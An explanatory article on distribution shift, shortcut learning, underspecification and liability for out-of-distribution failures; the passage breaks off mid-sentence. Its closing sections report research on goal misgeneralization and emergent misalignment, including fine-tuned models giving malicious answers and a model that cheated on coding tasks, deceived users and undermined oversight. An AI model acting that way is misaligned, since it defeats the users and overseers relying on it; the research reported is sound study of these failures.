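# Distribution Shift and Out-of-Distribution Failures: Are They Unforeseeable?

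## What is distribution shift, and what does it mean to foresee a failure?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. Error rates usually rise after such a shift. An out-of-distribution (OOD) failure is an error a model makes because an input or setting differs from its training data. Such failures occur in driver-assistance systems, medical software and language models. When one injures somebody, the developer can often truthfully say that nobody could have known the system would go wrong on that particular input. Critics reply that researchers have documented failures of this kind for years. Both claims can be true, because a person can know that something will go wrong without knowing where. Blame and liability depend first on what kind of knowledge the developer had.

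One example is a pedestrian detector, software in a car that draws a box around each person it finds in camera images and gives each box a confidence score. An automatic emergency braking system can use those boxes to decide when to brake. Suppose the developer collected nearly all of its images by day, and the customer drives home at night.

### Training, testing and the assumption behind them

Developers build such a detector from examples. Annotators draw boxes around the people in many thousands of street images. A training program runs the images through a neural network, compares the network's boxes with the annotators' boxes, and adjusts the network's numerical weights in small steps to reduce the disagreement. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so the network relies on whatever visual features reduced the error on those images. Some of these may be shortcuts, which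 predict the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions.

A network can partly memorize its training images, so developers measure its error on images they set aside before training, which is called held-out testing. For pedestrian detectors, the usual measure is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard rule that a pedestrian counts as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the annotator's box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

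The held-out miss rate is a good forecast of the miss rate on the road if the test images and the road images are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Under that assumption, if the true miss rate is 17 percent and the test set holds 10,000 pedestrians, the standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 10,000), or about 0.4 of a percentage point. But the standard error accounts only for random sampling error. If the developer also shot the test images by day, a larger test set makes the daylight estimate more precise but doesn't measure the miss rate in the dark.

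### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input, here a region of an image, and y for the right answer, here "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". P(x) describes how often each sort of image turns up. P(y) describes how often each answer is the right one. P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the image. The joint distribution of images and answers splits in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

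Researchers name each kind of distribution shift after the factor that changes, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describe.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. Nightfall is mostly a shift of this kind. Dark, low-contrast images were rare in the training set and are now common, but the correct label for a person in the dark is still "person".

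In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the frequencies of the answers, P(y), change, while the appearance of pedestrians and everything else, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a candidate region that holds a pedestrian is four times as likely to show a blurred upright shape as one that holds a post or a tree. On a shopping street, where one region in ten holds a pedestrian, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31 percent, that such a shape is a pedestrian. On a country road, where one in a hundred does, the odds are 4 to 99, or about 4 percent. A detector that learned on the shopping street will therefore raise too many alarms on the country road.

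Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, P(y|x). Suppose annotators labeled people on electric scooters as vehicles, and the carmaker later decides that the brakes must treat them as pedestrians. The same image now has a different correct answer.

Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. After midnight, for example, there is less light and fewer people are about. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that definitions in the literature often don't specify what happens to the distributions they don't mention. In the country road example, P(y|x) fell from 31 to 4 percent, though the definition of label shift requires only P(x|y) to stay the same.

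If the training set included a few night images, the example also fits what *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* lists as subpopulation shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups and only the proportions change. Li and colleagues ran eight published detectors on 8,311 street images and found that on average they missed 17.2 percent of men by day and 33.2 percent at night. At those rates, the same detectors would miss 18.0 percent of men overall if 95 percent of encounters were by day, and 25.2 percent if half were at night.

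Those averages do not show that missing night images caused the gap. The eight detectors came already trained from public repositories and differ in design, and the gap varies widely among them. For men, Faster RCNN, a general-purpose detector, went from 3.7 to 4.4 percent, while PRNet, a specialist pedestrian detector, went from 33.7 to 67.6 percent. Night images are also inherently harder. Neumann, Karg and Zhang, working with a large set of night-time street images, found that leading detectors did poorly at night even after training on night data. Some of the errors therefore come from distribution shift, because the images are unfamiliar, and others come from the images carrying less information.

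The case is harder if the training set had no night images. To tell whether P(y|x) has changed, one has to compare its values before and after at the same x, and a night image has no earlier value. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the usual definition of concept shift cannot be applied here. It proposes comparing answers across pairs of inputs, one from training and one from use, so that the two sets need not overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) chooses the pairs by optimal transport, a method that finds the way of turning one distribution into the other with the least total movement. Daylight data alone cannot establish that what the detector learned still holds at night, so someone has to collect labelled night images or argue from outside knowledge.

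*Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy* (2023) names biased sample selection and an environment that changes over time as the two main causes of shift. A developer can spot the first more easily. If a car's training images were all shot by day, the developer can find this bias by checking the recording times before any car leaves the factory. But no record available then will include a new kind of scooter that reaches the streets three years later.

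### Four grades of foresight

Before selling the car, the developer might know any of the following:

1. that some failure will occur;
2. how often failures will occur;
3. under what conditions they will occur, and what type of harm they will do;
4. on which input the detector will fail.

Knowledge of the first three sorts is class-level foresight. Knowledge of the last sort is instance-level foresight.

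Any developer who measures a miss rate above zero on held-out data can easily foresee that some failure will occur. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, and a fleet of cars meets 10,000 pedestrians, the chance that the detector misses nobody is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, assuming the misses are independent.

Forecasting a failure rate requires knowing more, because a rate applies only to a particular mix of conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reported in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) that cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. On unlit roads at night, there was no difference. A developer who knew only the 27 percent figure would have greatly overestimated the benefit for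 a customer who drives mainly on such roads. Rates also go out of date. Carrier Management (2025) describes closed-course tests by the motoring organization AAA in which a robotic dummy crossed in front of cars travelling at 25 mph. At night, the cars avoided it in none of the 2019 runs and in 60 percent of the 2025 runs. Closed-course results are not crash rates, but a change that large would make a 2019 forecast too outdated to use.

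For the night-time detector, the condition (darkness) and the type of harm (a car hitting a pedestrian) are publicly documented. In *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), the IIHS announced a petition to federal regulators and noted that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads. The safety standard that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024 requires new cars to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, reports that 2025 models still performed inconsistently in low light in the agency's preliminary tests. Testing can identify the conditions more precisely. Li and colleagues report an average miss rate for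 children of 41 percent by day and 63 percent at night, though the night figure is based on few children (68 in the dataset shot entirely after dark).

The particular inputs that defeat the detector can still be surprising. David Kidd and Watson Spivey of the IIHS tested three 2023 cars for *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. Smith (2025) reports the results in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*. The Honda and the Mazda at least slowed for a dummy in black, but they drove into the same dummy when it wore reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to see. The Mazda did better when the testers added a little street lighting, but much worse when they added slightly more. Kidd guessed that the moving strips confused the sensors, but a test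 of whole cars cannot separate the effect of training data from that of cameras, radar or braking thresholds.

Few people would have listed reflective clothing among the dangers before that test, but "pedestrians in reflective strips at night" is now a known condition of failure, and any carmaker can test for it. AAA did so later in 2025, and ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* reports that some systems stopped detecting the dummy altogether. The boundary between a class and an instance therefore moves as people investigate. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, Alexandra Frye borrows a related distinction from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt between conscious ignorance, which concerns what we know we do not know, and opaque ignorance, which concerns what we cannot yet imagine. Frye counts distribution shift as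 conscious ignorance, which seems right for darkness but was right for the reflective strips only from January 2025.

### The responsibility gap

In an influential argument in moral philosophy, *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the manual what it will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over control and responsibility. With machines that learn, there may be nobody who has that control or knows what the machine will do in a specific instance. In one of Matthias's cases, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The elevator had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, so the manufacturer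 could no longer "predict or control the specific behaviour of the elevator in a given situation", and neither could the operator. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms, because it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control and society will not give up such machines.

In the elevator case, Matthias's premise about unpredictability rules out only instance-level foresight. He insists that errors are unavoidable in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the elevator, and this amounts to knowing that some failure will occur. He also grants in a footnote that one might know from statistics that 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, but he sets this aside because it does not guarantee that no errors will occur. In his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, the programmer has even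 chosen the type of error, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. He allows in another footnote that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the elevator at all. His argument therefore also needs the premise that class-level foresight is not enough for responsibility, which later critics have challenged.

Most of Matthias's machines also keep learning after delivery. A detector whose weights the developer froze before sale is much easier to predict, because it normally gives the same output for the same image and the developer can collect any number of night images to test it on. But the developer still doesn't know exactly which images the fleet will encounter.

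### Negligence and product liability

A pedestrian whom the car injures can usually bring two kinds of legal claim. One is negligence, which is based on fault: she has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it acted less carefully than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused her injury. The Blog of the APA recounts how Air Canada lost a claim of this type, for negligent misrepresentation, after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information. Foresight is central to negligence because reasonable people take precautions against dangers they can anticipate. As a rule, the general type of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. For the daylight detector, a court would want to know whether the company tested at night, whether it had read the crash studies, and what it would have cost to gather night images or warn drivers.

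Product liability depends more on whether the car was defective than on how its makers behaved, so a manufacturer can lose despite having taken care. Depending on the legal system, a product may be defective if it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. An inadequate warning can also count as a defect. Foresight still matters, because American courts often weigh foreseeable risks when they judge a design or a warning, and many European countries excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But the injured pedestrian can largely set aside the developer's diligence and argue that a car sold for use at night, with brakes that the maker advertises as detecting pedestrians, ought to detect them in the dark.

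## Why do models that test well fail on unfamiliar inputs?

The daylight pedestrian detector could pass its held-out test because its developer also shot the test images by day. Other models fail after changes much harder to notice than nightfall. A network can often reach a high test score with a rule its developer never intended, and the developer can't tell from the score which rule it learned.

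### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by which data they work on. Most conceivable rules don't fit the training data. Of those that do, some fail on held-out data because they depend on coincidences in the training examples (overfitting). Others pass the held-out test and fail only when conditions change, because they depend on shortcuts. The intended rule passes the held-out test and still works when conditions change.

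One demonstration uses small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes were moved to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to sort by position rather than shape. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so a rule that counted white pixels would have passed the original test too. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the feature to use.

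A model can also use the background of a photograph as a clue, because cows usually stand on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) describes a recognition system that labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. Its top labels for cows on a beach included "mammal", "water" and "beach", but not "cow".

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using equal numbers of each. In 95 percent of the images, the background matches the label, with grass behind a cow or sand behind a camel. A rule based only on the background therefore scores 95 percent on the held-out test. A rule based on the animal's shape scores 90 percent, because some of the animals are far away or partly hidden. A customer then uses the network in a region where the background matches the label in only 10 percent of images. The background rule now scores 10 percent, while the shape rule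 still scores 90 percent.

If the two clues err independently, the background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5 percent of training images (0.95 × 0.10), while the reverse holds in 4.5 percent (0.05 × 0.90). When the clues conflict, the background is therefore right about two times in three. Following the background every time is the most accurate rule on these data, and combining the clues would not improve on it, so better training on the same images would not help.

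The held-out test can reveal this failure. About 50 of the 1,000 test images show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and a model that classifies by background alone gets all 50 wrong. A developer who scored those images separately would see the problem, but she would first have to suspect the background and label it in every image.

Geirhos and colleagues also blame the usual way of training classifiers, which rewards any feature that separates the classes, even one that has little to do with what makes an animal a cow. Standard networks rely so heavily on texture that they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) proposes a different objective, in which the model learns what images of each class look like as a whole and then picks the class that best accounts for a new image.

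### The chest X-ray studies

In medicine, a model can rely on clues to which hospital an image came from, much as an image classifier can rely on grass in the background. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on held-out images from the same hospitals and on images from elsewhere. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

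| Training hospitals | AUC inside | AUC outside |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Accuracy was lower on outside data in all five comparisons, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so the estimates there are imprecise.

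The pooled network's 0.931 comes largely from a shortcut. At Mount Sinai 34.2 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pooled network reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two, so a network could certainly have used this shortcut. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, though most parts of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

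To test the explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out patients but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who chose between these two networks by their held-out scores would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

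The problem can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency patients from ward patients without error, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The departments used scanners from different makers, and the system stored one maker's images with inverted colors. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

A more extreme case came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups announced networks that detected the disease on X-rays. They had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources, however trivial, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and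 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, had a similar drop when tested on the first set of images.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited individual X-rays. When they moved the left/right marker from a positive image to a negative one, the network's estimated odds that the patient had COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds. To check other explanations, the researchers tested simpler networks and, separately, limited the positive test images to those where a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.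 They found the same drop in both cases.

A test at an outside hospital can miss shortcuts of this kind. Networks can recognize a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at new hospitals too, so if either correlates with the disease in both the training data and the outside hospital's data, the test will overstate how well the network detects the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

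Some of these shortcuts are easy to find. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each check a dataset for one shortcut, such as image sharpness. In its tests, sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

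### Underspecification

In the cow example, the training data favored the wrong rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that remains even when the data favor neither rule. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score.

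Suppose the background agreed with the label in 90 percent of training images instead of 95. The background rule and the shape rule would then both score 90 percent on the held-out test. The network might learn either one depending on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets things like the network's starting weights. The developer could not use the test to choose between a network that learned the background rule and one that learned the shape rule, even though the first would score 10 percent in the new region and the second 90.

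The researchers looked for this effect by training the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. They checked that the copies had equivalent held-out scores, then ran stress tests on them. Some stress tests score subgroups separately, some alter the whole test set in a chosen way, and some change a single feature of an input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. The copies behaved differently from one another in every application the researchers examined, which included image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. If a mismatch between training data and use were the only cause of failure, all the copies should have failed alike.

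This makes it harder to predict a model's behavior from how it was trained. Stress test results for one version may not hold for the next, so a company that retrains its model every month has to repeat the tests every month. But developers can measure this uncertainty, at least for models they can afford to train several times.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

A developer might hope for a theorem that limits how badly a model can do elsewhere. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved one in *A theory of learning from different domains*, which appeared in print in 2010. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the new one the target, T. For every rule h in the class of rules that the model could learn:

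εT(h) ≤ εS(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the target error, the share of mistakes that the rule makes in the new setting. The terms on the right are:

- εS(h), the source error, which a held-out test estimates.
- d(S, T), the divergence. Take any two rules in the class and compare how often they disagree in the source and in the target. Half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair of rules.
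- λ, the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. If λ is large, no available rule works in both places.

The proof compares h with the rule that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most that rule's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target. By the definition of divergence, this rate is at most their disagreement rate in the source plus ½ d(S, T). Their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

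Suppose the class in the cow example contains only the background rule and the shape rule, and their errors are independent. The two rules disagree on 14 percent of source images and 82 percent of target images, so half the divergence is the difference, 0.68. The shape rule has a 10 percent error rate on both source and target images, so λ is 0.20. The bound for the background rule is 0.05 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.93, close to its true target error of 0.90. The bound for the shape rule is 0.10 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.98, although its true target error is only 0.10. A high bound therefore means that some rule in the class might fail badly, but it doesn't establish whether the developer's own rule will.

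A developer can't calculate this bound without knowing the target. To estimate the divergence, she needs a sample of target images, though not their labels. She can train a second classifier to tell source images from target images, and the more accurate it is, the larger the divergence. She can't calculate λ without target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues simply assume that some rule does well on both source and target. A developer who doesn't know where customers will use the product can't estimate either quantity. If she allows for every possible target, the right side of the bound can exceed 1, and then it places no limit on the error rate.

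The bound is weak for modern networks even when the target is known. Estimating the divergence from m unlabeled images on each side adds a penalty of 4√((2D log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m), where D measures how rich the class of rules is and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The network Zech and colleagues used had almost seven million parameters. With that number as a stand-in for D and 158,323 images on each side, the penalty is more than 100.

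### Larger models and broader data

The studies by Zech, DeGrave, D'Amour and their colleagues, published between 2018 and 2021, mostly examined networks trained on fairly narrow data. Developers have since trained much larger models on billions of captioned images from the web. Data on that scale will include many cows on beaches, so failures of the simplest kind should be less common.

Broad training seems to help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranks image classifiers by accuracy on out-of-distribution images, and 14 of the top 15 are vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The best of them reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model trained on a similarly large dataset without text, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

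*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. One of the tests, UrbanCars, resembles the cow example but adds a second shortcut. Each image shows a city car or a country car, pasted onto a city or country background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The researchers split the images into eight groups by car, background and object, and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group.

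On ImageNet, a standard test of general recognition, larger models usually did better, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. For worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When models differed only in size, the larger ones scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 lower on UrbanCars, though the UrbanCars results varied widely and about half of the comparisons favored the larger model. Three models that scored between 83 and 85 percent on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86, 74 and 31 percent on UrbanCars, so their ImageNet scores were a poor guide to choosing among them.

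The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars, and its quality also mattered. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7 percent on their worst groups, while models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size averaged 54.1 percent. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to the filtering alone, but the two averages cover different models, so other differences between them may contribute. The models they tested match images to short captions and are much smaller than the leading chat assistants.

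Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did test chat assistants in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They started with 11,225 picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911, and isolated 124 errors that they could trace to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. On those 124 questions, all 15 models they tried scored below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing. These scores exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty. They also generated new images with the same cues, which allow a fairer comparison. OpenAI's o3, which was not used to choose the questions, scored 50 percent on these images and 85 percent on ordinary questions. Companies have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the scores reflect performance in early 2025.

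Training can reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on generated images with misleading cues, and its accuracy on cues it had not been trained on rose from 35 to 78 percent. But its overall performance fell by 14 percent, which suggests that some of its earlier performance had depended on shortcuts.

Medical models usually have much less training data, and they still show the older pattern. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 X-ray model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of mostly later patients from the same institution. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* compares models that detect heart murmurs. On data like the training data, a network with 30 million parameters did no better than one with about a million, and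 results on outside recordings differed sharply from the internal scores.

Developers have made failures on unfamiliar inputs less common by using broader and cleaner data. Adding parameters has not reliably helped, so a model's size alone is little evidence that it will cope with such inputs.

### When the problem became common knowledge

Researchers knew of the general problem well before the current generation of neural networks. Ben-David and colleagues trace related work on biased samples to 1979 and published a first version of their theory in 2006. Geirhos and colleagues call shortcut learning "not a novel phenomenon" and list older names for it, including the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

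Evidence for particular uses came later. In November 2018, Zech and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tested whether networks for reading X-rays worked on data from hospitals not used in training. A radiology company could therefore have said in 2017 that its field had not measured the problem, but it could hardly have said that nobody had thought of it. In wildlife monitoring, *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) set up a public competition to identify animals in a region not included in the training data, and concluded that the best current methods could not handle the task. *WildIng* (2026) still uses images from the 2018 cow-on-the-beach paper to test recognition across regions.

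By the end of 2020, a machine-learning developer had little excuse for not knowing about this class of failure. D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote that year that concerns about shortcut learning were "now widespread". The same was true in medicine by mid-2021. *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published the final version of DeGrave and colleagues' study, and a US government website on patient safety listed it that June. The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), explained the findings in plain language.

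In 2020, two years after the pneumonia study, DeGrave and colleagues cited six COVID-19 papers whose data for patients with and without the disease came from different sources. The teams that built those models may not have known of the danger, but warnings with the information they needed had already been published.

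## Can a system stay competent in a new setting and pursue the wrong goal?

The classifiers in the cow and X-ray studies failed by giving wrong labels. A system that acts over many steps, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can fail in two ways when conditions change. It may lose its skill and get stuck, or it may stay skillful but pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a capability generalization failure and the second goal misgeneralization.

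"Goal" here describes a system's behavior, so the system need not want anything or store the goal internally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a system as misgeneralizing its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting with a little tuning, but does some other task well instead.

### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the agent, the program that plays the game, starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin.

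Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had only been collecting coins it happened to bump into.

"Reach the end" is also a guess about what the agent had learned, because it might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chose the agent's moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values.

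### Why the reward could not separate the goals

In every training level the coin was at the end, so an agent that ran to the end also got the coin. Let p be the share of levels with the coin somewhere else, and h the chance that an agent running to the end hits such a coin by accident. If agents never die on the way, one that seeks the coin averages a reward of 10, and one that seeks the end averages 10 − 10p(1 − h). In training p was zero, so the two rewards were identical. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, and neither would a better reward, since the reward was already correct.

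Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. When just 2 percent of levels had them (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. If p is 0.02 and h is one half, the end-seeking agent loses only 0.1 points per level on average, but that was apparently enough to affect training. In the cow example, exceptions in 5 percent of images didn't help because the shape rule made more mistakes than the background rule, whereas in CoinRun going for the coin is never the worse choice.

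A few exceptions during training are not always enough to correct the goal. In a second game, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers widened the region where the cheese could appear during training, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The exceptions may have taught it so little because heading for the corner still brought it near the cheese most of the time.

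Researchers have since tried other remedies in CoinRun. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the intended goal by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without reward information from those levels. This approach still requires access to the new levels.

### Two examples from other systems

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model trained without reinforcement learning. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the expression had none, as in 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before the answer. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known, but the ten dialogues fit equally well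 with the rule "ask at least one question first".

Their other main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that must visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, a bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot too and kept losing points, even though it received its past rewards as input.

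### Why competence can make the failure worse

When the researchers flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. When the sphere agent followed the misleading bot, it kept all its navigation skill but scored far below zero.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent causes harm only by accident, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach states as bad as that goal requires. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model makes the agent plan more competently toward the wrong result.

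In some products, incompetence is at least as dangerous as competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A pedestrian detector that stops working at night can kill somebody. The worst cases of wrong goals in this literature, such as a coding system that steals money to bribe the people who approve its work, are hypotheticals that Shah and colleagues themselves call "quite implausible" as written.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior in language models

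In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising change in a language model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model.

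At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in every field produced broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. More realistic training gave milder results. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment on the main test, but it deceived users and undermined oversight more often.

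Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas, characters that the model learned to imitate from its original training text. They searched GPT-4o's internal activity for features that had grown stronger after the bad fine-tuning. The most influential one is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. On this account, fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens the villainous character because that character makes such output more probable, and this also brings out the character's other habits.

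Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that the damage is too uneven to be a general change of character. They measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the fine-tuning examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer prompts drew worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Presenting the same training content in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

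They also instructed models to play an evil character and found an average correlation of only −0.08, which they take as evidence against the persona explanation. But the correlations for the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so strong trends in opposite directions largely offset each other in the average. Their other objection is stronger. If one internal direction caused misalignment in general, removing it should reduce misalignment in any affected model. But when they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

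Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is:

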